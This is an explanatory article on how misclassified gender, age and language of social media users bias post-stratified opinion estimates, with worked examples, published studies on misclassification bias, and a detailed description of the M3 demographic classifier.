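# How errors in inferred gender, age and language bias opinion estimates from social media

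## Why do researchers infer the gender, age and language of social media users?

Researchers in political science, public health and marketing use social media posts to estimate what a population thinks, such as what share of voters approve of a president or how many adults would refuse a vaccine. Posts are plentiful and, because people have already written them, cost less than interviews. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) cites a cost of 10 dollars for an online interview and 192 dollars for a face-to-face one.

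Survey respondents state their age and gender, but social media posts don't come with this information. Most of this research uses Twitter (now X), which never passed either on to researchers, as O'Connor, Golder and colleagues point out in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, their review of 74 studies. Researchers therefore run each account through a classifier, a program that assigns it to a category such as "woman" or "30 to 39", and use the result much as they would use a survey answer. An attribute obtained this way is called an inferred attribute.

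### Who is on the platform, and why more data does not help

Inferring users' gender, age and language matters partly because a platform's users differ from the general population. In a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 18% use X. The share was 31% among adults under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 and over. It was 23% among men and 14% among women, so if the population has about equal numbers of each, roughly 62% of X's US adult users are men.

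Frequent users are even more skewed. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 15% of men and 6% of women visited X daily. Pasek and colleagues (2020) note in *Who's Tweeting About the President* that the people who post are only a subset of an already unrepresentative group. The mix of users also changes over time. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X; two years later, Gottfried and Park found that 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans used it.

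It is tempting to think that a few million posts make up for this. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, show why they don't. They examined a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week in 2021 and asked whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. By May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, came much closer. The error of any sample mean, they explain, is a product:

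error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error. With 250 million adults, 250,000 respondents and opinion split evenly, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points. By this calculation, the Facebook survey in April 2021 was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people, even though its margin of error, which reflects only n, was tiny.

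### Strata and weights

Survey researchers have an old remedy for lopsided samples. They divide the population into strata, groups of people who share certain attributes, such as women aged 30 to 39. Two genders and four age bands make eight strata. If a census gives the size of each, the researcher can compute the mean opinion within each stratum of the sample and then combine the means in the proportions of the population:

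estimate = Σ (population share of stratum × mean opinion in stratum)

This is called post-stratification because the researcher forms the strata after collecting the sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on a blog post in the series *Survey Statistics*, describes it as "the analysis of unstratified sample data as if they were stratified".

If 40% of men and 60% of women favour a policy, the raw mean for the X users above, 62% of whom are men, is about 48%. Weighting each gender at one half gives the correct figure of 50%. This weighting corrects for differences in inclusion probability, the chance that a person in a given stratum is on the platform or in the sample. Women have a lower inclusion probability here, so each woman in the sample has to represent more people.

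When the census publishes totals for each attribute but not for combinations of attributes, researchers often use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one attribute's totals at a time and repeats the process until all the totals match.

Dividing each of fifty states into eight strata makes 400, and many of them will hold three or four users, or none. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps, which Marbach (2026) sets out in *Bounding MrP*. The researcher first fits a regression to the whole sample to predict opinion in every stratum, then weights those predictions by population shares, using the same sum as before. Because the regression uses the whole sample, predictions for strata with few users also draw on data from the others. In the simplified formula that Arletti and colleagues give, the estimate for a stratum is a weighted average of its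 own mean and the overall mean. The stratum's own mean gets the weight 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance within the stratum divided by the product of its sample size and the variance between strata. With a within-stratum variance of 0.25 and a between-stratum variance of 0.01, the stratum's own mean gets a weight of one sixth if the stratum has five users and 95% if it has 500.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can correct for some very unrepresentative samples. A training webinar from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) describes an online poll from the 2012 presidential election in which 93% of respondents were male, compared with 47% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested Mitt Romney would win by a landslide, but the estimates were good after MRP. But those respondents had reported their own attributes, which included party, ideology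 and 2008 vote as well as gender and age.

### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

Researchers working with posts have to infer each user's stratum from the account. The most common cue is the first name, because official birth records show how often each name was given to girls and boys. Some names are poor indicators of gender: *Beyond names*, by Fränti, Järviö and colleagues, lists Riley as 51% male. Profile pictures help if they show a face, but software finds one in only about 30% of them, according to a figure cited in the same paper. Biographies may include the user's pronouns or a word like "husband". Posts offer the most text, but Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, deliberately left them out of M3, their widely used classifier. Many users appear in a sample only once,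 which leaves little text to classify. Also, if the same words determine both a user's stratum and the user's opinion, the two measurements distort each other.

Platforms and free software label the language of individual posts, so researchers must infer a user's language from those labels. Fränti and colleagues gave a user a main language if at least 75% of the user's tweets were in it. In their collection of about 343,000 accounts, mostly from Australia, Britain and the United States, 82% of users had English as their main language and 14% had no main language. Researchers can use language to define strata where speakers of different languages hold different views. Other classifiers, including M3, also take language as an input, so an error in the inferred language can cause further errors.

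A classifier usually computes a probability for every category. The documentation of *M3 Inference*, the software package for M3, prints the results for a sample account: 0.68 for age 40 or over, 0.15 for 18 to 29, 0.11 for 30 to 39 and 0.05 for 18 or under. These are class probabilities. Most studies keep only the largest and record the user as "40 or over", which is a hard label, and the 32% chance of some other age drops out of the analysis. (For the same account M3 also gives a probability of 0.75 that it belongs to an organisation, in which case it has no age.)

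Researchers can exclude less certain labels by requiring a higher probability, but this leaves more users unlabelled and can change the gender balance of the sample. Fränti and colleagues ran M3 without pictures and compared its gender labels with those that students had assigned by hand. When they accepted whichever gender was more probable, they could label 63% of users, and 65% of the labels agreed with the students'. With a probability threshold of 95%, agreement rose to 79%, but only 28% of users had a label, and the proportion of women among labelled users fell from 38% to 26%. A study that weighted on gender would have started from a different sample depending on the threshold.

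### Reading a confusion matrix

To find out how good the labels are, a researcher needs some users whose true attributes are known, and tabulates truth against label. The table is a confusion matrix. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, works with a small one of 40 cases, which reads as follows with women and men in place of his abstract classes:

| | Labelled woman | Labelled man | Total |
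|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Men | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Recall, calculated along the rows, is the share of women or men whom the classifier labelled correctly. It is 60% for women (15 of 25) and 67% for men (10 of 15). Precision, calculated down the columns, is the share of users with a given label for whom that label is correct. It is 75% for users labelled as women (15 of 20) and 50% for those labelled as men (10 of 20).

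The F1 score of a category is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 0.67 for women and 0.57 for men in this table. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.62. Each category counts equally however few people are in it, which makes macro-F1 popular for data with categories of very different sizes. But macro-F1 doesn't show who is mislabelled as what, which is what matters for opinion estimates. In this table, half the users are labelled as women, but 62.5% actually are.

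Opitz then doubles the number of men without changing the classifier. Recall stays the same for both genders. Precision for women drops from 75% to 60%, because there are now more men to misclassify as women, and precision for men rises to 67%. Precision measured on one platform therefore doesn't apply to another with a different gender balance. Recall is more likely to hold if women and men on the new platform are about as easy to recognise as on the first.

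O'Connor and colleagues found published F1 scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.31 to 0.94 for age. They concluded that the methods could not be meaningfully compared because the studies differed in their data and reporting.

### Three uses, with different stakes

Inferred attributes serve three purposes, and a wrong label does not do the same harm in each.

Some researchers use inferred gender, age and language to choose whom to sample. If older women are rare on a platform, researchers can draw extra accounts labelled as older women and invite their owners to a survey. Wrong labels waste invitations, but they need not bias the survey's results, because the researchers know the rate at which they sampled each labelled group and can ask respondents how old they are.

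Errors in inferred labels matter more when researchers use the labels for weighting, because a label the user did not report then determines how much that user counts. These errors affect both the apparent make-up of the sample and the mean opinion of each stratum.

The third use is to compare the views of groups, such as women and men. *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters* (Hughes, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of demographic variables for such comparisons as one of the limits of social media data. When gender is inferred wrongly, some men are counted as women and some women as men. If these errors are unrelated to opinion, the two groups' views look more alike than they are.

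Researchers often use the same set of inferred labels for two purposes. Barberá (2016) trained classifiers on nearly 250,000 Twitter users whom he had matched to US voter records, then applied them to 500,000 others. He used the results to compare groups' attention to politics and to estimate presidential approval with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP).

### Self-reported and perceived attributes

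Inferring an attribute assumes that there is a true value for the label to match, and studies differ on what that value is. It can be self-reported, as when a biography reads "26 y/o dude", or perceived, as when an annotator judges it from the profile. In the review by O'Connor and colleagues, 24 studies built their own labelled data. Of these, 11 relied on annotators and 11 on automatic or semi-automatic cues such as self-reports, gendered words and names.

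Wang and colleagues trained their classifier, M3, largely on users' self-descriptions, but tested it in 32 languages against the majority label from three annotators per profile. The annotators' agreement was 0.81 for gender but only 0.57 for age, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. High accuracy on such a test means that the classifier matches annotators' perceptions, which may be wrong even when the annotators agree. Census tables mostly record what people or their households reported, so weighting perceived labels to census totals mixes two definitions of age and gender. The mismatch is worst for people whose age or gender strangers misjudge.

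O'Connor and colleagues found that 41 of the 44 studies that developed their own gender classifier allowed only "male" and "female", so non-binary users are either mislabelled or left out. They are not a negligible group on social media. Among the 13,447 users who declared pronouns in Fränti and colleagues' data, 7% were classed as non-binary, although the 4% of users who declare pronouns are hardly typical of the rest. Adding a third category to the classifier is not enough, because post-stratification also needs a population total for that category.

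### When every label is right

Suppose that half the women under 30 in a country favour a policy, and that those who favour it are twice as likely to post. Two thirds of the women under 30 who post will then favour it. If the same holds in every other stratum, the post-stratified estimate will be 67% when the true figure is 50%, even if all the labels are correct and the census is up to date. Flöck (2020) notes in a footnote to *Demographic inference and corrections for non-representativeness* that reweighting corrects for how well each stratum is represented, but not for which kinds of people within it join the platform.

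Arletti and colleagues give reasons to expect this sort of selection. Members of online panels tend to be more politically engaged than the public, and supporters of a candidate who is doing well may be more willing to answer. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models* gives the example of social trust, which may make people more likely both to respond and to disapprove of Donald Trump. Weights that ignore trust then leave a sample with too many people who disapprove of him. The vaccine surveys fit this pattern. The Facebook survey that was 17 points off had been weighted on age and gender, and Bradley and colleagues found that a Census Bureau survey that also weighted on race and education was still 14 points too high.

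Weights work better when they include traits closely related to the opinion being measured. In *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) asked 949 Twitter users and a probability sample of 2,001 people the same questions. The Twitter users were younger and broadly more liberal. Weights based on demographics, psychological and technology-related traits, and political ideology reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 attitudes. The researchers had data on these traits because they had asked about them in a survey.

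## How does a wrong label change an opinion estimate?

Suppose people on a platform hold the same opinions as people of the same age elsewhere, so there is no selection of this kind. Post-stratification on users' true ages would then give the right answer, but post-stratification on inferred ages usually wouldn't. An example with two age groups shows why.

Half of a population is under 40 ("young") and half is 40 or over ("old"). A policy has the support of 70% of the young and 40% of the old, which makes 55% overall. On the platform 80% of users are young, so the raw mean is 64%. A researcher collects 1,000 users and labels them with a classifier whose recall is 90% for the young and 60% for the old:

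| | Labelled young | Labelled old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The labels reproduce the sample's age balance exactly, because as many young users are labelled old as old users are labelled young. But the two mislabelled groups hold different opinions. The users labelled young are 90% young and 10% old, so their mean is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. Those labelled old are 60% old and 40% young, so their mean is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52%. Weighting each stratum at one half, to match the census, gives an estimate of 59.5%, which removes only half of the original 9-point error.

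### A labelled stratum is a mixture

In general, the mean opinion of the users who share a label is a weighted average over the true groups:

mean under a label = Σ (share of the labelled users who belong to a group × mean opinion of that group)

For the group that the label names, this share is the label's precision. Post-stratification then multiplies the mean of a mixture by a census share that describes a true group. With two groups, subtracting the true figure from the estimate leaves a remainder:

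bias = (m₁ − m₂) × [P₂ × (1 − p₂) − P₁ × (1 − p₁)]

Here m is a group's mean opinion, P its share of the population and p the precision of its label, with 1 for the young and 2 for the old. In the example, the bias is 30 points × (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 4.5 points. The term in square brackets is the excess weight of the young. They are half the population but carry 65% of the weight, because they make up 90% of the stratum labelled young and 40% of the stratum labelled old.

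Mixing also makes the age groups look more alike:

gap between labels = (p₁ + p₂ − 1) × true gap

With precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap is half its true size, 15 points instead of 30. The smaller gap also explains why weighting fell short, because the post-stratified estimate can be written another way:

estimate = raw mean + (population share of the young − share labelled young) × gap between labels

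This gives 64% + (0.5 − 0.8) × 15 points = 59.5%. Weighting shifts the raw mean in proportion to the gap between the strata, so halving the gap halves the correction. Later sections describe how a researcher who knows the error rates can try to undo the mixing.

### Accuracy and age balance are poor guides

The classifier in the example labels 84% of users correctly. Suppose a new version raises recall for old users from 60% to 80% but lowers it for young users from 90% to 88%. Accuracy rises to 86%, but the estimate gets slightly worse, at 59.8%, because the bias depends on how impure each stratum is relative to the other. The share of correctly labeled users rises from 90% to 95% in the young stratum, but only from 60% to 62.5% in the old one, because the platform has so many young users to mislabel.

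An estimate can still be correct when the classifier gets the age balance wrong. For example, a classifier might label 87.5% of users young, which is too many, but have a precision of 90% for both labels. If the means in the two labeled strata are 67% and 43%, weighting them equally gives exactly 55%, the correct value. The excess of young people in one stratum offsets the shortage in the other.

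Weighting can even bias an estimate that needed no correction. For example, on a platform where half the users are young, the raw mean is already correct, at 55%. But the original classifier, with its recall of 90% and 60%, labels 65% of the users young, so the researcher gives users with that label less weight and gets an estimate of 52.5%.

A plausible age balance is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) shows that with two categories, the count under a label is unbiased only if precision equals recall. They are equal in the first example, at 90% for the young and 60% for the old, but usually they differ. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels 100,000 companies, of which 10,000 are web shops. It misses 1% of the shops and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other companies,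 so on average it counts 10,350 shops, 3.5% too many.

Meertens and colleagues also point out that this relative bias doesn't depend on the number of cases. With ten million users instead of 1,000, the researcher in the first example would still get 59.5%, but with a far narrower margin of error. Li, Scholtus and van Delden (2023) note in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics* that misclassification also adds some variance to statistics for subpopulations.

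### When errors depend on opinion

So far, we have assumed that the old users the classifier mislabelled hold the same opinions as those it labelled correctly. If their opinions differ, the labelling error is opinion-dependent, meaning that within the same true group, the chance of being mislabelled varies with a person's opinion.

In the first example's confusion matrix, 120 of the 200 old users are labelled old. Of the 200, 80 support the policy and 120 oppose it. The classifier could produce the same 120 labels by labelling 30% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents as old (24 + 96), or 90% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents (72 + 48). In both cases, errors among the young remain unrelated to opinion.

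| Old users labelled correctly | Support, labelled young | Support, labelled old | Estimate | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of supporters, 60% of opponents | 67% | 52% | 59.5% | 15 points |
| 30% of supporters, 80% of opponents | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| 90% of supporters, 40% of opponents | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0 points |

The estimate and the age gap are both exactly right when old opponents are easier to recognise, even though one user in six has the wrong label. If old supporters are easier to recognise instead, the age gap disappears and weighting doesn't change the estimate. Recall, precision, accuracy and macro-F1 are the same in every row.

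If errors among the young can also depend on opinion, this confusion matrix is compatible with an even wider range of estimates, from 40% to 70%.

A label's mean can go wrong because the label takes in outsiders and because it loses members. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the resulting bias for two groups. Their formula simplifies to:

error in a label's mean = (1 − precision) × (mean of outsiders − mean of members kept) − (1 − recall) × (mean of members lost − mean of members kept)

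In the middle row of the table, the old stratum keeps 120 old users, 20% of whom support the policy. It loses 80 old users and gains 80 young users, and support is 70% in both groups, so the error is zero. In the bottom row, the stratum keeps old users with 60% support and loses old users with only 10% support. The error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 24 points, so estimated support is 64% instead of the true 40%.

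### Classifiers that read the posts

Opinion-dependent error is a particular risk when a classifier infers age or gender from the same posts that reveal the opinion. Suppose the policy is a cut in state pensions. Old users who oppose it may write about their own pensions, which reveals their age, while old supporters give fewer clues. That would resemble the middle row of the table. If old supporters give more clues instead, perhaps by saying they want the cut for their grandchildren's sake, the result is closer to the bottom row. The researcher can't tell from the classifier's overall scores which case applies.

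Political speeches offer some evidence that errors in inferred gender can depend on a speaker's politics. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five language models to guess the gender of members of the European Parliament from their speeches. The models were right 60% to 65% of the time, while always answering "male" would have been right 59% of the time. The researchers then read the explanations for 200 of the most confident mistakes by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It tended to mistake far-left men for women because they spoke about equity and justice, and conservative women for men because their arguments were critical or structured.

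Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ParlAI Vote*, counted such cues in 792 confident mistakes by the same model. Of the 176 explanations that mentioned "economic" topics, 145 led to a wrong guess of "male". Of the 68 that mentioned "human rights", 65 led to a wrong guess of "female". If women who talk about the economy differ politically from women who talk about human rights, a researcher using these labels would move the first group into the male stratum and keep the second in the female stratum.

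Both analyses cover only mistakes, so they do not give the error rate for each party or topic. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its guess, and politicians speak more formally than most people write on social media. The evidence makes it likely that text classifiers make errors that depend on people's opinions, but it does not show how large this effect is.

Removing political posts from the classifier's input may not stop users' politics from affecting their age or gender labels, because the remaining posts can still contain information about their politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models reliably identified users' political alignment even from discussions that were not explicitly political.

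The opinion measure also contains errors, which may coincide with the labelling errors. A program that takes a sarcastic post literally may misjudge both the writer's view and the writer's age. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), a statistical tutorial, describes the same problem in electronic health records, where an error in one variable can lead to correlated errors in others. The tutorial adds that most of the literature on measurement error deals with errors in either the outcome or the covariates, but not both.

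These are reasons to prefer classifiers that ignore posts, as M3 does. A user's first name does not depend on what they post. Language models with web access may already work this way. The three tested in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) inferred gender mainly from users' names. But even when a classifier ignores posts, its errors may still be related to opinion.

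### Gaps that grow instead of shrinking

Research on inferred race shows how a classifier's errors can depend on an outcome that is not one of its inputs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bank approves every loan application in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B. It rejects every application in a poor neighbourhood, where 30 people belong to group A and 70 to group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. A classifier that assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood produces a gap of 100 points.

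The classifier uses no information about loans, but where people live affects both their label and the bank's decision. The classifier labels as group A exactly those members of group B who get loans. In real data on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, Chen and colleagues also found that labelling applicants by the make-up of their neighbourhood overstated the difference in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones.

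*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) tested a widely used method that infers a voter's race from surname, neighbourhood and party. Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters report, so the researchers could check each label against the voter's own answer. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Johnson. For these voters the method relies heavily on neighbourhood, so it labels many Black people in mostly white, wealthy areas as white. In the wealthiest areas it mislabelled nearly every Black voter.

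In North Carolina, labelling errors made the difference in neighbourhood income between Black and white voters look larger. The median was $48,435 for voters who reported being Black but $41,193 for those labelled Black. The figure for white voters hardly changed, so the difference grew from about $13,600 to $21,100. Errors unrelated to income would have made the difference look smaller.

Argyle and Barber also calculated turnout by dividing the number of voters with each racial label by a census count of eligible citizens. This put Black turnout at 38.7%, compared with 58.6% using self-reported race, and White turnout at 69.1%, compared with 62.9%. The gap grew from about 4 points to about 30. The Black turnout estimate was too low because the census count included Black voters whom the method had failed to label as Black, while the voter count left them out.

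This shows that the rule "misclassification makes groups look more similar" holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, although none of it involves social media, age or gender. A name classifier could produce the same pattern if the people it misclassifies differ from others of their gender in income, region or background, and opinion varies with those traits.

### Choosing whom to survey with a wrong label

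Wrong labels do less damage when they only determine whom to survey. Suppose the researcher in the example invites 100 of the 200 users labelled old and 100 of the 800 labelled young, and all of them answer. The probability of selection is one half for a user labelled old and one eighth for a user labelled young. The researcher weights each respondent by the inverse of this probability, 2 or 8, whatever age the respondent reports.

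On average, this sample shows 64% support, the same as the 1,000 users from whom the researcher drew it, whether or not the labelling errors depend on opinion. That figure is right for the platform but not for the population. Because the respondents have now stated their ages, the researcher can post-stratify on true age and correct the estimate to 55%.

Dropping the selection weights once the true ages are known does no harm if the labelling errors are unrelated to opinion, but it can bias the estimate if they are related. When they are unrelated, the sample contains on average 70 old respondents, 60 labelled old and 10 labelled young, and 28 of the 70 support the policy, which is the correct 40%. If old supporters are easier to recognise as old than old opponents are, as in the bottom row of the table, 37 of the 70 support it, or 53%. The selection weights bring this back to 40%, because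 the 10 old respondents labelled young, nearly all of them opponents, each count four times as much as the 60 labelled old.

*Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a survey of US hospital patients about research and trust in the healthcare system. The survey used the race and ethnicity in patients' health records to oversample minorities, then asked respondents to report their own. At one hospital, 94% of respondents recorded as white identified as white, but only 53% of those recorded as Hispanic identified as Hispanic. The errors also varied with the answers. Among respondents recorded as Hispanic, the record was right for 61% of those who did not trust the healthcare system and 49% of those who did.

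The researchers used these error rates in a simulation. They generated a population of 100,000, drew 500 people from each of five recorded groups, and estimated how trust depended on true race and income. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared three analyses. One did not adjust for how the sample was drawn, one added recorded race to the regression as a predictor, and one weighted each person by the inverse of their selection probability.

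When the errors were unrelated to trust, all three analyses gave nearly unbiased results, and the weights only reduced precision. The standard error of the coefficient for Asian patients was 0.27 with weights and 0.21 when the analysis ignored the design. When the errors depended on trust, only the weighted analysis came close to the true coefficient for Asian patients, which was −0.50 on the log-odds scale. The weighted analysis gave −0.52 on average, ignoring the design gave −0.81, and adding recorded race as a predictor gave −2.16. The coefficient for low income, which was not used in the sampling, was accurate in every analysis.

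Mitani and colleagues recommend oversampling small groups even when the labels are imperfect, and using the selection weights whenever the errors may depend on the outcome. Their advice doesn't cover nonresponse. Only 16% of the patients in the original survey responded, and trust in the healthcare system may well have influenced who did.

Two studies from other fields are consistent with this. Mulrow and Woodburn's *An Investigation of Stratification Errors* simulated samples of US company tax returns in which misplaced zeros had put some companies in the wrong size stratum. When 3% of companies were in the wrong stratum, keeping the original selection weights gave an estimate of total assets within 0.03% of the true figure. Moving the sampled companies to their correct strata and adjusting the stratum sizes by the number of companies moved overstated the total by 4%. These results were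 preliminary and had no estimates of precision.

*A note on stratification errors in the analysis of clinical trials* (2023) concludes that, in trials that assign treatments within strata, stratification errors unrelated to patients' outcomes make the design less efficient but do not change the best analysis.

A selection weight corrects for how the researcher selected people with a given label, so the label is the right basis for the weight even when it is wrong about their age. Post-stratification, by contrast, uses the label as if it were the person's true age.

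### Inferred groups as predictors in a regression

Many studies use inferred attributes in a regression to estimate how opinion varies with age or gender. The regression in MRP can use them too, but MRP then weights the prediction for each labeled group by the population share of the true group.

With inferred age as the only predictor, the regression coefficient is the difference in support between users labelled young and users labelled old, so errors unrelated to opinion shrink it. When the regression includes other predictors, label errors can also create apparent effects that don't exist. Suppose that in the first example 80% of the young users and 40% of the old ones live in cities, and that living in a city has no effect on opinion. Among users labelled young, support is 68% in cities and 62.5% elsewhere. Among those labelled old, it is 57% in cities and 45% elsewhere. City users are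 more likely to be truly young than users elsewhere with the same label, so a regression that controls for inferred age attributes part of the age effect to living in a city.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, simulated an outcome that depended on a two-category attribute and one other variable, then replaced the attribute with a classifier's labels. When the classifier was 72% accurate and its errors were unrelated to the outcome, the estimated effect of the attribute was much too close to zero. A second classifier was 74% accurate, but its errors depended on the outcome, so people with high outcome values were more often wrongly left out of the category and less often wrongly included. The estimated effect then had the wrong sign.

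TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that misclassification can exaggerate an estimated effect, contrary to the common belief that it only weakens effects. In a linear regression with one predictor, errors unrelated to the outcome only weaken the effect. With several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even unrelated errors can exaggerate it.

In one example, researchers used Perspective, an accurate classifier of toxic comments. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 92% of 448,000 comments from news sites, but it labeled comments toxic somewhat too often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression based on its labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. With the human annotations, the researchers could detect no such relationship. The errors here were in the outcome variable, as they are when software infers opinions from posts.

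The researchers also reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported scores such as precision or recall, and 19% stated explicitly that their classifier had mislabelled some texts. Only one study corrected its results for the errors.

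## How does a multilingual classifier infer gender and age from a profile?

A classifier's inputs and training examples determine which people it mislabels. M3 is a useful case because Wang and colleagues built it to supply labels for population weighting and published its design and test results in detail. The name stands for multimodal (it processes pictures and text), multilingual (it covers 32 languages common in Europe, including Arabic and Turkish) and multi-attribute (it infers gender, age and whether an account belongs to an organisation). Flöck, one of its developers, explains that before M3's release in 2019, comparable tools used either pictures or text, and those that used text were mostly limited to English.

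### From a profile to probabilities

M3 uses four parts of a Twitter profile: the display name ("Anna Novak"), the handle ("@annan84"), the short biography and the profile picture.

M3 scales the profile picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through DenseNet, an image-recognition network in which each layer also receives the output of earlier layers. The picture doesn't have to show a face, because the network learned other cues during training, such as an association between certain sports and men. M3 can therefore label more users than commercial face-analysis software can, but a woman whose picture shows a football match may be more likely to be placed in the male stratum.

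Each of the three text fields has its own network, which processes the text one character at a time. A word-based system would need an enormous vocabulary to cover 32 languages. Processing characters also helps the network detect word endings, which indicate gender in many languages. For names and biographies, M3 keeps the 3,000 most frequent characters and represents any other character by its general type.

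M3 turns each character into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and attaches a second embedding for the user's language. The same letters can mean different things in different languages. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italian and a woman's name in German. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes the combined sequence in both directions, carrying information from one character to the next. The researcher has to supply the language, and the *M3 Inference* documentation recommends detecting it from the biography or the posts with a program called CLD2, even where Twitter's own data include a language field.

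Wang and colleagues trained the picture and text networks separately, removed their final layers and joined them through two new layers of 2,048 units each. The joined network has three outputs, one for each attribute. Gender has two categories and age has four: 18 or under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 or over. They chose these age bands because they could match them to census tables and because even people struggle to judge age more precisely from a profile.

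M3 puts everyone aged 40 or over in one age band, so even with perfect labels, weighting can't correct for a platform that has plenty of users in their forties and few over 65. M3 also gives no probability for a combination such as "woman aged 30 to 39". Researchers who need one have to multiply the gender and age probabilities, which assumes that the two are unrelated once the profile is known.

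Wang and colleagues describe the gender probability as a position on a continuum, because people can emphasise or play down their gender in a profile. But they trained M3 on users who had declared themselves male or female, so a probability of 0.6 may mean that the profile contains little evidence of gender.

The organisation output keeps companies and clubs from being assigned a gender, an age and a weight. On a public test set in which about 10% of accounts belonged to organisations, M3 recognised 99% of the people and 81% of the organisations, compared with 64% of the organisations for the best earlier system. At these rates, in a sample of 900 people and 100 organisations, M3 would label roughly 906 accounts as people, and about 19 of those would be organisations.

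### The cost of ignoring posts

M3 ignores posts because samples often contain few per user and because researchers may use the same text to measure opinion. This makes its inferences less accurate, especially for age.

Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *DADIT*, tested M3 and a language model on 1,119 Italian Twitter users whose gender and age they had checked by hand. They withheld the users' names, which nearly always reveal gender in Italian, and masked any statement of age. M3 used biographies and pictures, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 for gender and 0.41 for age. The language model, which they had trained on similar Italian users, used biographies and posts, and reached 0.87 and 0.60. Without the posts, its age score fell to 0.33.

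M3 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it lacked the names it normally uses and had not been trained on this group of users, who all followed Italian politicians or parties. But on German users, for whom neither system had special training, the model that used posts was again better at predicting age, scoring 0.46 against M3's 0.26. Posts clearly contain information about age that profiles don't. Whether researchers should use that information depends on how much the resulting errors vary with opinion, which Lupo and colleagues did not test.

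### Training for languages with few labels

To train M3, Wang and colleagues needed millions of users whose gender or age they knew. They searched a 10% sample of tweets from 2014 to 2017 for biographies with phrases such as "mother of two wonderful kids", and for tweets wishing a user a happy birthday. They then replaced the revealing word in the biography with a placeholder, so M3 had to rely on other cues. This gave them 3.98 million profiles with a gender label and 1.20 million with an age label. But they wrote search patterns for only five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Swedish), and most of the profiles were in English.

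Wang and colleagues used three techniques to make M3 work in the other languages. The most productive was co-training, which treats a profile's picture and text as two views of the same person. When one network labels a profile with high confidence, that label becomes a training example for the other. The team started with pictures, arguing that visual signs of age and gender vary less between languages than words do.

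Suppose an unlabelled Slovenian profile has a clear photograph of a woman. The picture network gives a probability of 0.97 for "woman", above the required 0.9. The profile's name and biography are then added to the text network's training data, labelled "woman", as an example of how a Slovenian woman describes herself. Once trained, the text network labels further profiles, and its confident labels help train the complete system. For age, the developers required a probability of only 0.7 for picture labels.

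They applied this to 37 million unlabelled profiles in the 32 languages, which raised the number of profiles with a gender label to 14.53 million and with an age label to 2.61 million. Nearly three quarters of the gender labels in the final training data came from M3's own networks, not from users. The probability threshold excludes uncertain labels but not wrong ones that the networks gave a high probability. If the picture network classifies some group of women as men with high probability, the text network learns to associate their names with men.

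Wang and colleagues also translated training biographies word by word with bilingual dictionaries, because online translation services would have been too slow and expensive for millions of profiles. They kept a translation only if the dictionary covered at least 80% of the words. The translations read poorly, but many biographies are just lists of nouns, which translate fairly well this way. The method can get grammatical gender wrong. A woman who writes "teacher" in English would write "nauczycielka" in Polish, but a dictionary may give the masculine form, "nauczyciel". The developers acknowledge that the translations preserve topics better than word forms.

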